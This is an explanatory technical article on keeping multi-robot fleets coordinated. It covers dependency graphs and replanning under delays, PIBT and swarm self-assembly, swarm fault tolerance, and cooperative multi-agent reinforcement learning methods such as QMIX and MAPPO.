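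Planners can also use the probability that each action will be late. Zahrádka and colleagues cite work in which such a planner produced shorter real makespans than standard planners did. Other planners reduce the number of places where paths cross, so robots have fewer chances to delay one another. But if the paths interact at all, a long enough delay can still cause a collision if the robots keep to their scheduled times.

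### Keeping the order and dropping the clock

Robot 2 can cross safely once it has confirmed that robot 1 has left, whatever the time. The simplest way to ensure this order is to make all robots finish each step before any of them starts the next. But then a single straggler, an agent so slow that others must wait for it, would hold up the whole fleet, including robots at the other end of the building.

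An action dependency graph makes robots wait only for the robots whose paths they share. A central program builds the graph from a finished plan. Each action in the plan becomes a node, and an arrow from one action to another means the first must finish before the second may start. Type 1 arrows link each robot's successive actions, since a robot cannot leave a location before arriving there. Type 2 arrows link actions of different robots. If the plan sends robot 1 through a junction before robot 2, an arrow runs from robot 1's move out of the junction to robot 2's move into it.

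During execution, each robot sends a message to the central program whenever it completes an action. The program marks the arrows that lead out of that action as satisfied, and releases any action whose incoming arrows are all satisfied. The robots keep to the planned routes and order of crossings, but the timing of each move depends on when the actions before it finish, not on the planned times. Many language-model agent workflows have the same form, since one step cannot begin until another has delivered its output.

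*A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues, 2020) proves that robots which obey such a graph never collide with each other and all reach their goals in finite time. The Type 2 arrows prevent collisions, because a robot cannot start to enter a shared location until the one before it has moved out. The proof that the robots finish assumes that the graph contains no cycle, meaning no chain of arrows that leads back to where it began. As long as any actions remain unfinished, at least one of them does not depend on another unfinished action, so at least one robot can move. Because the number of actions is finite, the robots eventually complete the plan.

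If four robots are in a small ring and each may move only after the robot in front has left, none can ever start. A planner can avoid such a cycle with a small modification as long as the map has more locations than robots, which Berndt and colleagues say is typical of warehouses.

The proof also requires a finite number of delays, each of finite length. If a robot breaks down for good, every robot that depends on it, directly or indirectly, waits forever. Lost messages have a similar effect, because the central program cannot release an action until it receives a message that the previous one is complete. A false message is more dangerous. If robot 1 misreads its position and reports that it has left the junction, the program will send robot 2 in while robot 1 is still there. The graph includes only robots, so each robot still needs its own sensors to avoid hitting a person standing in an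 aisle.

Robot 1 normally finishes moving out of the junction at step 4, and robot 2 then moves in and arrives at step 5. If robot 1 is five steps late, it reaches the junction at step 8 and finishes moving out at step 9, so robot 2 arrives at step 10. The robots don't collide, but robot 2 waits five steps while the junction is empty for most of that time.

Such waits can spread. Any robot due to follow robot 2 elsewhere may now have to wait too, and Zahrádka and colleagues warn that in extreme cases one late action can hold up the entire fleet. The graph lets the central program forecast this. It estimates when each action *a*′ will start and end from the actions *a* that have arrows leading to it:

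$$t_{\text{start}}(a')=\max_{a\to a'}t_{\text{end}}(a),\qquad t_{\text{end}}(a')=t_{\text{start}}(a')+\text{duration}(a')$$

Whenever a robot reports a completed action, the program replaces the estimated time with the actual time and recalculates everything that depends on it. It can then compute the slack for each Type 2 arrow, which is how long the second robot will have to wait for the first. In this example, the slack at the junction rises from zero to five steps as soon as the program accounts for robot 1's delay.

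### Changing who goes first

Letting robot 2 cross first would avoid the whole wait. Robot 2 would enter at step 5 as planned and be out at step 6, two steps before robot 1 arrives.

Berndt and colleagues do this with a switchable version of the graph. For each Type 2 arrow, they define a reverse arrow that prevents the same collision but has the robots cross in the opposite order. The original arrow runs from robot 1's move out of the junction to robot 2's move in, and its reverse runs from robot 2's move out to robot 1's move in. The program must choose exactly one arrow from each pair. Choosing neither would allow a collision, and choosing both would create a cycle in which each robot has to wait for the other.

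The choices also depend on one another. If two robots must pass through a narrow corridor in opposite directions, reversing their order at one end but not at the other would let both enter and meet in the middle. This too appears as a cycle in the graph. The program therefore looks for the cycle-free combination of arrows with the lowest total completion time, and it cannot reverse an order that the robots have already carried out. With *m* pairs there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations, though many are invalid. Berndt and colleagues formulate the choice as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. They solve it repeatedly during execution, using the latest measured delays. In their simulations, robots completed their routes faster than with the fixed order.

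Reversing the order saves time only if robot 1 is more than two steps late. If robot 1 is *d* steps late and the order stays the same, robot 2 waits *d* steps. If robot 2 goes first instead, robot 1 cannot enter before step 7, so it waits 4 − *d* steps if *d* is less than 4 and doesn't wait otherwise. The table shows when robot 2 reaches the junction under each arrangement, assuming the central program knows how long the delay is.

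| Arrangement | Robot 1 on time | 1 step late | 2 steps late | 5 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, by the clock | 4 | Collision | 4 | 4 |
| 1-robust plan, by the clock | 5 | 5 | Collision | 5 |
| Dependency graph, fixed order | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Dependency graph, order can change | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

When robots follow a plan by the clock, a long delay can be harmless even when a shorter one would make them collide. If robot 1 is five steps late, for example, robot 2 has already left the crossing when robot 1 arrives. But this is luck, because the planner never checked what happens when the robots cross in that order, and they might meet head-on in the next aisle.

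The length of a delay may be unknown, for example when a person is blocking the way. Zahrádka and colleagues describe the bidirectional temporal plan graph, which does not require an estimate of that length. Before execution, the method identifies crossings that robots could safely make in either order, and the first robot to arrive at each one goes first. This needs no optimisation during execution, but the resulting order may not be the best one. Robots can also settle priority entirely among themselves, without an advance plan, as in priority inheritance with backtracking.

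Kottinger and colleagues keep every robot on its original route and repair the plan only by adding waits. They argue that this is useful where a human controller has to approve plans, as in air traffic control or the transport of hazardous materials, because the routes on the screen stay the same. If one robot falls behind, halting all the others until it can continue is always a safe repair. Finding the fewest additional waits is the hard part.

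In one example, a late red robot is about to collide with a green one. Making the green robot wait one step would put it in the way of a blue robot. The blue robot is about to cross just ahead of a line of 100 others, so delaying it by one step would mean either holding it for another 100 steps or holding up the whole line. The best repair is to make the green robot wait two steps or to hold the red robot for one more. A rule that resolved each collision with the shortest possible wait would miss this.

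Kottinger and colleagues prove that the general problem is APX-hard, so for some margin, it is NP-hard to guarantee a repair within that margin of the optimum. In their experiments, however, conflict-based search quickly found the fewest additional waits after a single delay, with up to 1,000 robots. It was fast because each robot could only wait or continue along its route, which leaves far fewer options than planning new paths. With more delays and many robots, conflict-based search became too slow, but faster methods that don't guarantee the fewest waits still performed well.

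### Finding new routes

Sometimes no order of crossing works well. In an example from Zahrádka and colleagues, the best plan sends two robots through the same narrow corridor in single file, red before blue. If the red robot falls far behind, it would be better for the blue one to go first, but blue would then stop at its goal and block red's way. The red robot needs to take a longer route instead, which requires computing a new path.

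Replanning lets the planner change anything it could choose at the start, including routes as well as the order of crossings. Any standard path-finding program can do this. Of these repairs, only replanning can deal with a robot that has broken down permanently, because the new plan can treat that robot as an obstacle. However, replanning requires a larger search than reordering, and the new plan may be identical to the old one.

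Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, measured how often a new plan helps. They simulated 5 to 25 robots on four maps, the largest of which had 49 × 49 cells. The robots followed an optimal 1-robust plan under a dependency graph, and each action took one second. In every run, an obstacle appeared in a free cell that a robot was due to visit three seconds later, and stayed for at least three seconds. Robots that found their next cell blocked waited until it cleared. The planner could not see the obstacle. The researchers then repeated each run, but had the planner compute a new optimal plan once, at a random time. One tenth of these times fell before the obstacle appeared and the rest after. This produced 12,000 comparisons.

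Without an obstacle, the robots' completion times added up to 348.0 seconds on average. With the obstacle and no replanning, the average was 367.7 seconds, just under 6% more. The obstacle added less than 11 seconds in half of the runs, but more than 74 seconds in 5% of them.

Replanning at a random time barely changed the average time, even excluding computing time, and in rare cases it made things worse. The researchers suggest two reasons. The planner could not see the obstacle, so the new plan might be delayed by it even more than the old one. The new plan also could not start until the robots had finished any actions already under way. Only about 7% of the comparisons showed a saving, but the largest savings were close to 200 seconds.

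To recognise those few cases during execution, Zahrádka and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate how many seconds a new plan would save. Its input was 42 numbers describing the map, the plan and the current state of the dependency graph, including how late recent actions had been and how much the slack had grown. A predicted saving of at least one second triggered replanning. The researchers used 8,400 comparisons for training and 3,600 for testing.

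| Test result | |
|---|---|
| Cases in which a new plan would save more than one second | 254 |
| Cases in which the network called for a new plan | 301 |
| of these, justified | 230 |
| Total saving available | 5,047 seconds |
| Total saving achieved | 4,775 seconds |

The network achieved 94.6% of the available saving. Its unnecessary calls did little harm, and the worst one cost two seconds.

That percentage is a share of the available saving, which was only a small part of the time lost to delays. In the 254 cases where a new plan helped, it would have recovered an average of 29% of the lost time even with perfect prediction. In most other runs it would have recovered nothing. If obstacles caused the same average delay in the test runs as in the whole experiment, they added roughly 71,000 seconds, of which the network's decisions recovered about 7%. Most of the lost time came from robots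 waiting for something that a new plan could not remove.

The available saving might be larger with better timing. In each comparison, the planner could replan only at one randomly chosen moment, and the network only had to decide whether it should. A system that watched the whole run could wait for a better moment or replan more than once, though the researchers leave repeated replanning for future work. They also don't say whether they kept comparisons with the same starting positions and obstacle together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the test may have been easier for the network than a new warehouse would be.

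The researchers also shuffled the values of each input in turn to see how much the predictions worsened. The useful inputs were the total delay of recent actions, the largest delay of any one robot and, to a lesser extent, the growth in slack. The size of the map and the length of the plan hardly mattered. An earlier version of the system, from 2025, used only slack to decide when to replan. Slack indicates how a delay will spread to other robots, but in these tests past delays were more useful for prediction.

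Computing the new plan added very little to the robots' combined time on these maps. To calculate the added time, the researchers multiplied the planner's running time by the number of robots that had not yet finished, as if they all stood still while it ran. With 20 robots and a planner that takes a tenth of a second, this adds two seconds. With 500 robots and a planner that takes two seconds, it adds 1,000 seconds, more than any time saving in the experiment. Larger fleets would therefore have to keep moving while the planner works, or use a faster planner that does not guarantee an optimal plan.

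The destinations in this experiment never changed, so a new plan could help only by reducing the effects of a delay. A dispatcher like the one Li, Tinka and colleagues tested has to replan every few timesteps anyway to give the robots their next destinations, so each new plan also accounts for any delays so far.

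## Local rules without a planner

A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate through local interactions, without a program that plans for the whole group. Some swarms elect a temporary leader, but usually each robot decides for itself what to do as it goes. The Kilobots, about a thousand small robots built at Harvard, are a well-known example. As of 2014, only a few swarms had exceeded 100 robots, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm*.

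### How a thousand robots form a shape

A Kilobot is a robot about 3 centimetres wide that moves on vibrating legs. In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm*, Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014) had Kilobots arrange themselves into flat shapes, although each could exchange messages only with robots within about three times its own diameter. All the robots run the same program and store the same picture of the target shape. The experimenters pack them together and place four "seed" robots at the edge of the group to mark where the shape should start and which way it should face. The robots then do the following.

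1. The seeds send out the number 0. Every other robot takes the lowest number it receives from a neighbour and adds one, so its number shows roughly how many robots lie between it and the seeds.
2. A robot at the edge of the crowd starts to move if none of its neighbours has a higher number. The robots farthest from the seeds therefore tend to leave first.
3. The moving robot follows the edge of the group, keeping a constant distance from the stationary robots. It works out its own coordinates from its distances to stationary robots that already know theirs.
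4. Once its coordinates are inside the picture, it keeps going until it is about to leave the shape again or comes up against a stopped robot with the same number. It stops there, and later arrivals can use it to work out their own positions.

The robots fill the shape in layers, starting at the seeds. No robot has an assigned place, and where each one ends up depends on when it set off and which robot was in front of it. The final shape, however, is decided centrally before they start. Unlike fire ants, which build a bridge when they reach water, the Kilobots need someone to give them a picture of the bridge first. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein calls the ants' ability "a whole other level of intelligence".

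The robots follow one another around the same edge, so a slow one holds up those behind it. Rubenstein and colleagues had to add algorithms to handle slow robots and collisions that stalled the formation. Nagpal says in *Autonomous robots* (2014), a Harvard press release, that the group learned more about such large-scale failures from tests on real robots than it could have from simulation.

### When every robot waits for another

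Local rules can also bring a group to a halt. Suppose four robots reach a crossroads at the same moment from four sides, and each gives way to the robot on its right. All four wait forever, even though every robot is working and has followed its rule correctly. This is a deadlock, a state in which each member of a group is waiting for another to act first.

Giving the robots different priorities helps, because one of them may then always go, but a lower-priority robot can still block it. Suppose robot A, with priority 9, wants to enter the cell where robot B, with priority 4, is standing, and B can escape only into one free cell beside it. If the robots choose in order of priority, robot D, with priority 6, chooses before B and may take that cell. B is then trapped, and A has to wait because of D.

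Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) solves this by letting B borrow A's priority. In *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019) designed it for robots that keep receiving new destinations. At every timestep, PIBT chooses one move for each robot as follows.

1. The robot with the highest priority chooses the neighbouring cell closest to its destination.
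2. If a robot of lower priority is standing there, that robot inherits the higher priority and must immediately choose a cell to move to. It may push a third robot in the same way, and so on down the line.
3. If the last robot in the line finds a free cell, it reports success back along the line and all of them move in the same timestep.
4. If the last robot is boxed in, it stays where it is and reports failure. The robot that pushed it then tries its next-best cell. This is the backtracking.
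5. The remaining robot with the highest priority then chooses, until every robot has a move.

In the usual version, a robot's priority rises with time and drops when it reaches its destination.

PIBT can also move robots that block each other in a ring. Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two block of cells, and each has to move to the next cell clockwise. The first pushes the second, the second pushes the third, the third pushes the fourth, and the fourth takes the cell that the first is leaving, so all four move at once. If an action dependency graph made each robot wait until the one in front had left, all four would wait forever.

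### What PIBT guarantees

Okumura and colleagues prove that if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of at least three cells, every robot reaches its destination in finite time, however many robots there are. The loop ensures that the highest-priority robot can always advance. If it needs to move from cell *u* to cell *v*, the robot at *v* can go round the rest of the loop, pushing others ahead of it if necessary. In the worst case, every robot on the loop shifts by one place and the last one ends up in *u*. The highest-priority robot therefore gets one cell closer to its destination at every timestep. When it arrives, its priority drops and another robot takes its place, so every robot eventually has the highest priority.

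If no two cells are more than *D* steps apart and there are *n* robots, this argument limits any one journey to *nD* timesteps. For 1,000 robots in a warehouse 100 steps across, that is 100,000 timesteps, or more than a day at one step per second. Most robots arrive far sooner because they also make progress while others have priority, but the guarantee is too weak to base a delivery time on.

It also doesn't guarantee that all the robots will be at their destinations at the same time. A robot that has arrived has a low priority, so others may force it to move away. This matters little in a warehouse, where a robot that has made a delivery leaves for its next job anyway, but it would matter in a drone show.

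The condition about loops excludes dead ends. Suppose robot X is at the closed end of a narrow aisle and needs to leave, while robot Y, which has a higher priority, needs to enter. Y pushes X, but X has nowhere to go, so Y waits. X can't push Y because its priority is lower. If both priorities rise at the same rate, their order never changes and the robots remain stuck. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) describes this failure and proposes temporary priorities to resolve it. A conflict-based search, by contrast, would have planned for one robot to wait outside before either entered the aisle.

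PIBT plans greedily, only one step ahead. The highest-priority robot takes its best cell even if this delays all the others, so the resulting routes can be arbitrarily bad, as *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out. In practice, the routes are often acceptable. On a large map with 1,000 robots, Okumura and colleagues found complete sets of routes in at most five seconds on an ordinary laptop, with costs averaging less than 1.5 times the optimum.

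Turning causes more trouble because the proof assumes a robot can leave its cell in the next timestep, but many warehouse vehicles first have to rotate on the spot. The robot behind may then drive into a cell that is still occupied. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) tests vehicles that also cannot stop instantly. The original PIBT scored 0.76, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.00 in four settings, while a version in which a pushed robot can reserve a short sequence of moves scored 1.00 in all four.

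*Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (Yukhnevich and Andreychuk, 2025) restores the guarantee in a similar way. Its robots choose sequences of three to five actions, such as "turn, wait, move forward". If the top robot plans to enter a cell on the third action, the robot standing there has two timesteps to turn before it must leave. The top robot then gets closer to its destination within three timesteps instead of one. The method also lets robots change a choice made earlier in the same timestep, up to a limit, because longer sequences produce more conflicts.

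### Local conflicts on a central computer

PIBT reads like a set of rules for how robots should treat each other, but usually a single program holds all the positions, runs through the robots in order and sends out the moves. Its successes are therefore not usually successes of decentralised control. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk ran every method they tested on a single processor thread, and their own method chose moves for 10,000 robots in under a tenth of a second.

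In terms of who decides and when, this is a dispatcher like Li, Tinka and colleagues' warehouse planner, except that it plans only one timestep ahead and replans after every timestep. If the central computer fails, every robot stops, as with any other dispatcher.

The method could still run on the robots themselves, because each push involves only neighbours. In the abstract of an earlier version, Okumura and colleagues state that their implementation can be fully decentralised without global communication. That seems right, but in a queue of 50 robots, a push has to travel from the first to the last and a reply has to come back before the first can safely move. That takes 98 consecutive messages within a single timestep, and one lost message leaves the whole queue waiting. The robots must also agree on when each timestep begins. A central program doesn't need these messages because it handles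 the whole chain in its own memory.

So PIBT's speed is good evidence for deciding late and looking only a short way ahead, but weak evidence on whether robots should decide for themselves.

The League of Robot Runners, a programming competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, supports this reading. Entrants write software for simulated robots that keep receiving new destinations, and the goal is to complete as many tasks as possible. In the version Yukhnevich and Andreychuk describe, the software has one second to choose the robots' next actions, and the whole fleet loses a timestep for every second the software runs over. The first round, in 2023, drew 825 submissions from 25 teams, according to the competition's *Call For Participation*. The 2024/5 season drew 1,513 from 50 teams.

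The winning entries in 2023 and 2024/5 both used variants of PIBT. The 2023 entry combined a windowed version with large neighbourhood search, which spends the rest of the second trying to improve the moves already found. In Yukhnevich and Andreychuk's version of this search, the program picks a robot at random, temporarily gives it the highest priority, lets it choose again and keeps the result if the fleet as a whole benefits. www1.ru's *Russian Scientists Win International Robotics Competition* (2025) reports that a team from HSE University in Moscow, which included Yukhnevich and Andreychuk, took first place in every category in 2024/5.

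Both winners also used guidance weights that penalise congested routes, so that robots spread out. Judging a change by its benefit to the whole fleet, or setting weights for the whole map, requires information that no single robot has. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk later compared an improved method with both winners on the competition's five maps. The improved method was best overall on three maps and won most of the tests on the other two, though Yukhnevich and Andreychuk had designed one of the methods being compared.

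Neither season tested how the robots cope with random delays. The 2026 edition adds simulated mechanical or communication problems that may stop robots from carrying out a planned move on time (Chen, 2026, *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*). One track supplies the task assignments and the planner, and entrants write only the policy that handles delays during execution. This is a much better test for PIBT, because its chains and rings work only if all the robots in them move together. The organisers scheduled the results for 7 August 2026. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) gives a coding agent PIBT and the 2023 winner as starting points. It still relies on the 2024 problems because the later archives were not yet public when it was written.

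### Predicting a swarm from its average

Forecasts of a robot swarm's behaviour as a group can be good even when nobody can predict where each robot will go. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, reviews models that track the average number of robots in each state rather than individual robots. These models suit robots whose next state depends only on their present one.

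Here is an invented example. Of *N* robots, *S* are searching for objects and the other *N* − *S* are carrying one home. A searching robot finds an object at an average rate α, and a trip home takes τ seconds on average. The average number of searchers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\frac{N-S}{\tau}-\alpha S$$

The first term counts robots that get home and start searching again, and the second counts searchers that find something. The number settles where the two are equal, at

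$$S=\frac{N}{1+\alpha\tau}$$

If each of 100 robots finds an object every 50 seconds of searching on average (α = 0.02) and each delivery trip takes 50 seconds, then 50 robots are searching at any time and the swarm delivers one object per second. If ten robots disappear, it delivers 0.9 per second. Both rates hold only if objects stay plentiful and the robots don't get in each other's way.

If 100 robots act independently and an average of 50 are searching, the standard deviation is 5, or 10% of the average. With 10,000 robots, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, or 1%. Models of the average can also work for small groups. Lerman and colleagues cite a study of task allocation in ants in which the average matched a full random model with as few as ten ants, and another in which it matched simulations of 16 to 24 robots.

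The average behaviour of swarms is a poor guide to what any particular swarm will do when its robots' behaviour is strongly correlated. Lerman and colleagues consider strong correlation unlikely where agents are fairly independent and each responds to only a few local conditions. But it can still arise when one faulty robot affects all the others.

### Is a swarm robust because no robot is indispensable?

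Many researchers treat robustness as inherent to swarms. Giusti (2023) writes in *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* that the distributed nature of such systems guarantees robustness to agent failure. Lerman and colleagues argue that failed agents "can be pulled out entirely or replaced" without much effect on the group. The foraging example above seems to support this view, since losing a tenth of the robots reduces deliveries by a tenth.

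Redundancy makes a robot swarm more reliable if robots fail independently, a failed robot drops out without disturbing the others, and the remaining robots can do the job. Independence is doubtful because all the robots in a swarm typically run the same program. If there is a 2% chance that a bad software update disables all of them, the chance of success can't exceed 98%, no matter how many robots there are.

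A swarm can violate the assumption that failed robots simply drop out, even when the failures are independent. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied robots that have to stay together while moving towards a beacon. A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle, and the others go round it and leave it behind. A robot whose motors fail while its electronics still work is worse, because it keeps signalling that it is a member of the group. Its neighbours try to stay with it, so it anchors the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield found that with such partly failed robots, reliability falls quickly as the swarm grows.

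A simple calculation shows why size can help in one case and hurt in the other. Let each robot work with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. If failed robots drop out and at least 90% of the group must work, the chance of success is

$$P_{\text{drop out}}=\sum_{k=0}^{n/10}\binom{n}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{\,n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of failures. If any failure anchors the whole group, every robot must work:

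$$P_{\text{anchor}}=0.95^{\,n}$$

| Chance of success | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Failed robots drop out, 90% must work | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Any failed robot anchors the group | 0.60 | 0.006 |

With 100 robots, the swarm can spare ten and loses five on average, so it nearly always has enough. But with that many failures, at least one robot will almost certainly act as an anchor. The lower row is an extreme case, since a real swarm might pull free of a single stuck robot, and not every fault creates an anchor. The table also shows how an average can mislead. A 60% success rate for ten robots that risk being anchored means that they reach the beacon in 60% of runs, not that they get 60% of the way in each run.

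*Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* describes its algorithm as highly robust to variability and error. This is compatible with Bjerknes and Winfield's result, because Rubenstein and colleagues added rules specifically for slow robots and stalled formations. The robustness came at least partly from those rules, and the swarm's size alone would not have provided that protection.

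### Finding the faulty robot

The natural reply to Bjerknes and Winfield is that robots should detect faulty neighbours and stop cooperating with them. In the beacon task, the others would ignore the stuck robot's signals and treat it as an obstacle. Its partial failure would then have the same effect as a complete one, which the swarm can tolerate.

An early method, described in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009), has robots flash their lights in synchrony and treat a neighbour that stops flashing as faulty. This works for a robot that has shut down, but one with dead motors and healthy electronics would keep flashing unless it also tested its own motors, so the method could miss the fault that holds a swarm in place. Later methods therefore monitor a robot's behaviour. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms with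 an Artificial Antibody Population Model* (O'Keeffe, 2024) uses a model inspired by the immune system to detect gradual wear, which can be harder to notice than a sudden breakdown.

Swarms need a different way to isolate robots that send false information. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots spend digital tokens to contribute to a shared estimate and earn tokens back if their contributions are useful. Robots that keep sending bad data run out of tokens and lose their influence, so no central computer has to decide which ones to exclude.

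A swarm must detect failed robots very reliably to regain the advantage of size. Suppose again that 90% of the robots must work and that any undetected failure holds the group in place, but that the swarm has some probability of finding and isolating each failed robot.

| Failures found and isolated | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.94 |

When nine out of ten failures are detected, the large swarm does much worse than the small one. The large swarm has ten times as many robots that might fail unnoticed, so it does better only when the detection rate reaches about 99%.

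A more sensitive detector would catch more faults but also exclude more healthy robots. If the swarm of 100 found every real fault but wrongly isolated 5% of its working members, its chance of still having at least 90 robots would fall from 0.99 to about 0.62. Designers have to set the threshold according to which mistake does more harm. They can wait for better evidence if a stuck robot only blocks an aisle briefly, but when it holds the whole group in place, it may be worth losing several healthy robots to be sure of isolating it.

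## Learned local policies

Engineers wrote the local rules for the Kilobots and PIBT by hand. Agents can also learn such rules by trial and error, usually in simulation, where collisions damage no hardware. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act together and receive a shared reward, and an algorithm gradually changes their policies to increase that reward.

### What training settles

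Most cooperative multi-agent learning methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions and the full state of the simulation. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations and whatever messages the design allows. Designers can also train and run a single policy for the whole group, which requires a constant link to a centre, or let each agent learn from its own information alone.

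A learned policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, but like any policy, the network chooses actions only at run time. Agents trained this way decide locally, like the robots that react to their neighbours, although a central process chose all their rules together.

All of a trained policy's responses at run time come from training. The policy adapts within the situations it was trained on. In other situations, the network still produces an action for every observation, but nobody has checked whether the action makes sense, and the team may cope no better than one that follows a script. Researchers can test this by training a team, changing one thing and measuring the change in its score.

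The range of training situations can be very narrow. SMAC's StarCraft scenarios always begin with the same units in the same places, so teams that received only the timestep and an identity number could do well on many of them. *SMACv2* also examined teams that had trained with full observations. For most of a fight, the timestep alone was enough to predict the values these teams had learned, with an error of about 5–10%. The teams therefore had little need to observe the enemy, though they may still have done so.

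The researchers then built scenarios with random units and starting positions. Teams that received only the timestep failed to learn a good policy on any of these maps, including those where ordinary learned policies often won. Because the scenarios varied during training, a fixed script was useless, and agents had to learn to respond to their situation.

### How QMIX lets each agent choose alone

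Ten robots with five actions each have 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost 9.8 million, joint actions. Even if an algorithm has learned which joint action is best, a robot that cannot see what the others see still has to pick its own part. QMIX, one of the best-known methods, gives each agent *i* its own value function *Q<sub>i</sub>*, which scores that agent's actions using only its own history. During training, a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into *Q*<sub>tot</sub>, an estimate of the team's expected return. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes the condition on the mixing function *f<sub>s</sub>* in state *s* as

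$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

The function is monotonic, which means that raising one agent's score can never lower the team's.

This is enough to let each agent choose alone. Suppose the agents start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to the action with their own highest score. Each switch raises that agent's score or leaves it the same, so *Q*<sub>tot</sub> never falls. The starting joint action could have been any of the 9.8 million, so the agents' separate best choices together maximise *Q*<sub>tot</sub>. Each robot compares five numbers and needs no message from the others.

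An earlier method, VDN, adds the agents' scores. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the newer method, pointed out that this is more restrictive than necessary. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a heavy shelf and nothing otherwise. A sum cannot represent this reward, because one robot's lifting would have to add the same amount whether or not the other lifts. Lifting never lowers the reward, so a monotonic function can represent it.

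The mixing network stays monotonic because its weights are never negative. A separate network calculates them from the full state, so the state can change how much each agent's score counts but cannot reverse the order of an agent's actions. After each step, the algorithm compares *Q*<sub>tot</sub> with a target,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{u}'}Q_{\text{tot}}(s',\mathbf{u}')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best joint action **u**′ in the next state *s*′. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference. At run time the agents use only their own value functions, so they need neither the mixing network nor the full state.

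A limitation of QMIX is that an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what the other agents do at the same moment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that some problems do not fit this restriction, and that QMIX may not estimate the team's values accurately for them.

### MAPPO's shared critic

MAPPO has no such restriction. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes it, the method trains a policy network, which turns local observations into probabilities for each action, and a critic, which estimates the expected return *V*(*s*) from the current state. In the simplest version, the difference between the return that follows and the critic's estimate is the advantage:

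$$\hat{A}_t=\hat{R}_t-V(s_t)$$

The algorithm makes the agents' latest actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the critic predicts ten deliveries and the robots make twelve. The advantage is two, and every robot, including those that contributed nothing, becomes somewhat more likely to repeat what it did. Over many runs, most of this undeserved credit averages out.

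According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), all the agents share one critic and may also share a policy network. The agents don't need the critic after training, so it can take the whole state as input, which can make learning less noisy. If an aisle at the far end of the warehouse is blocked, a critic given only robot 12's surroundings will predict too many deliveries, and the algorithm will penalise whatever robot 12 did. If the critic's input includes the blockage, it predicts fewer deliveries, and the algorithm doesn't penalise robot 12's action.

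MAPPO also limits how far a policy can move in one update. Let *q* be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. The algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(q\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(q,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value of *q* outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.05, raising the probability of a good action by more than 5% brings no further gain in that update.

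In the SMACv2 scenarios, MAPPO, which uses a central critic, performed almost identically to IPPO, in which each agent learns with a critic that sees only local information. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) conclude from theory and experiments that a central critic is not always better.

### Settling for the safe choice

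Two robots that meet in a corridor pass quickly if both keep left or both keep right, collide if one keeps left and the other right, and pass slowly but safely if either waits. The corridor is invented, but the payoffs come from a game that Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) analyse in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right | B waits |
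|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **A keeps right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **A waits** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A designer who looks at the table will tell both robots to keep left, or both to keep right. Robots that learn by trial and error may never learn to do this. At the start of training, B chooses at random, so keeping left earns A an average of 1/3, while waiting earns 1. The same is true for B, so both learn to wait. Suppose each now waits 80% of the time and tries each side 10% of the time. Keeping left earns 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.8, still less than 1. Keeping left is better than waiting only if the other robot keeps left more than three times as often as it keeps right. As long as both explore the two sides evenly, they continue to wait and earn half what they could.

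Neither QMIX nor VDN can represent this table, because whether keeping left is good for A depends on what B does. If VDN learns from random choices, it ranks waiting highest. MAPPO's critic does not have this limit, but its policies can still converge to waiting.

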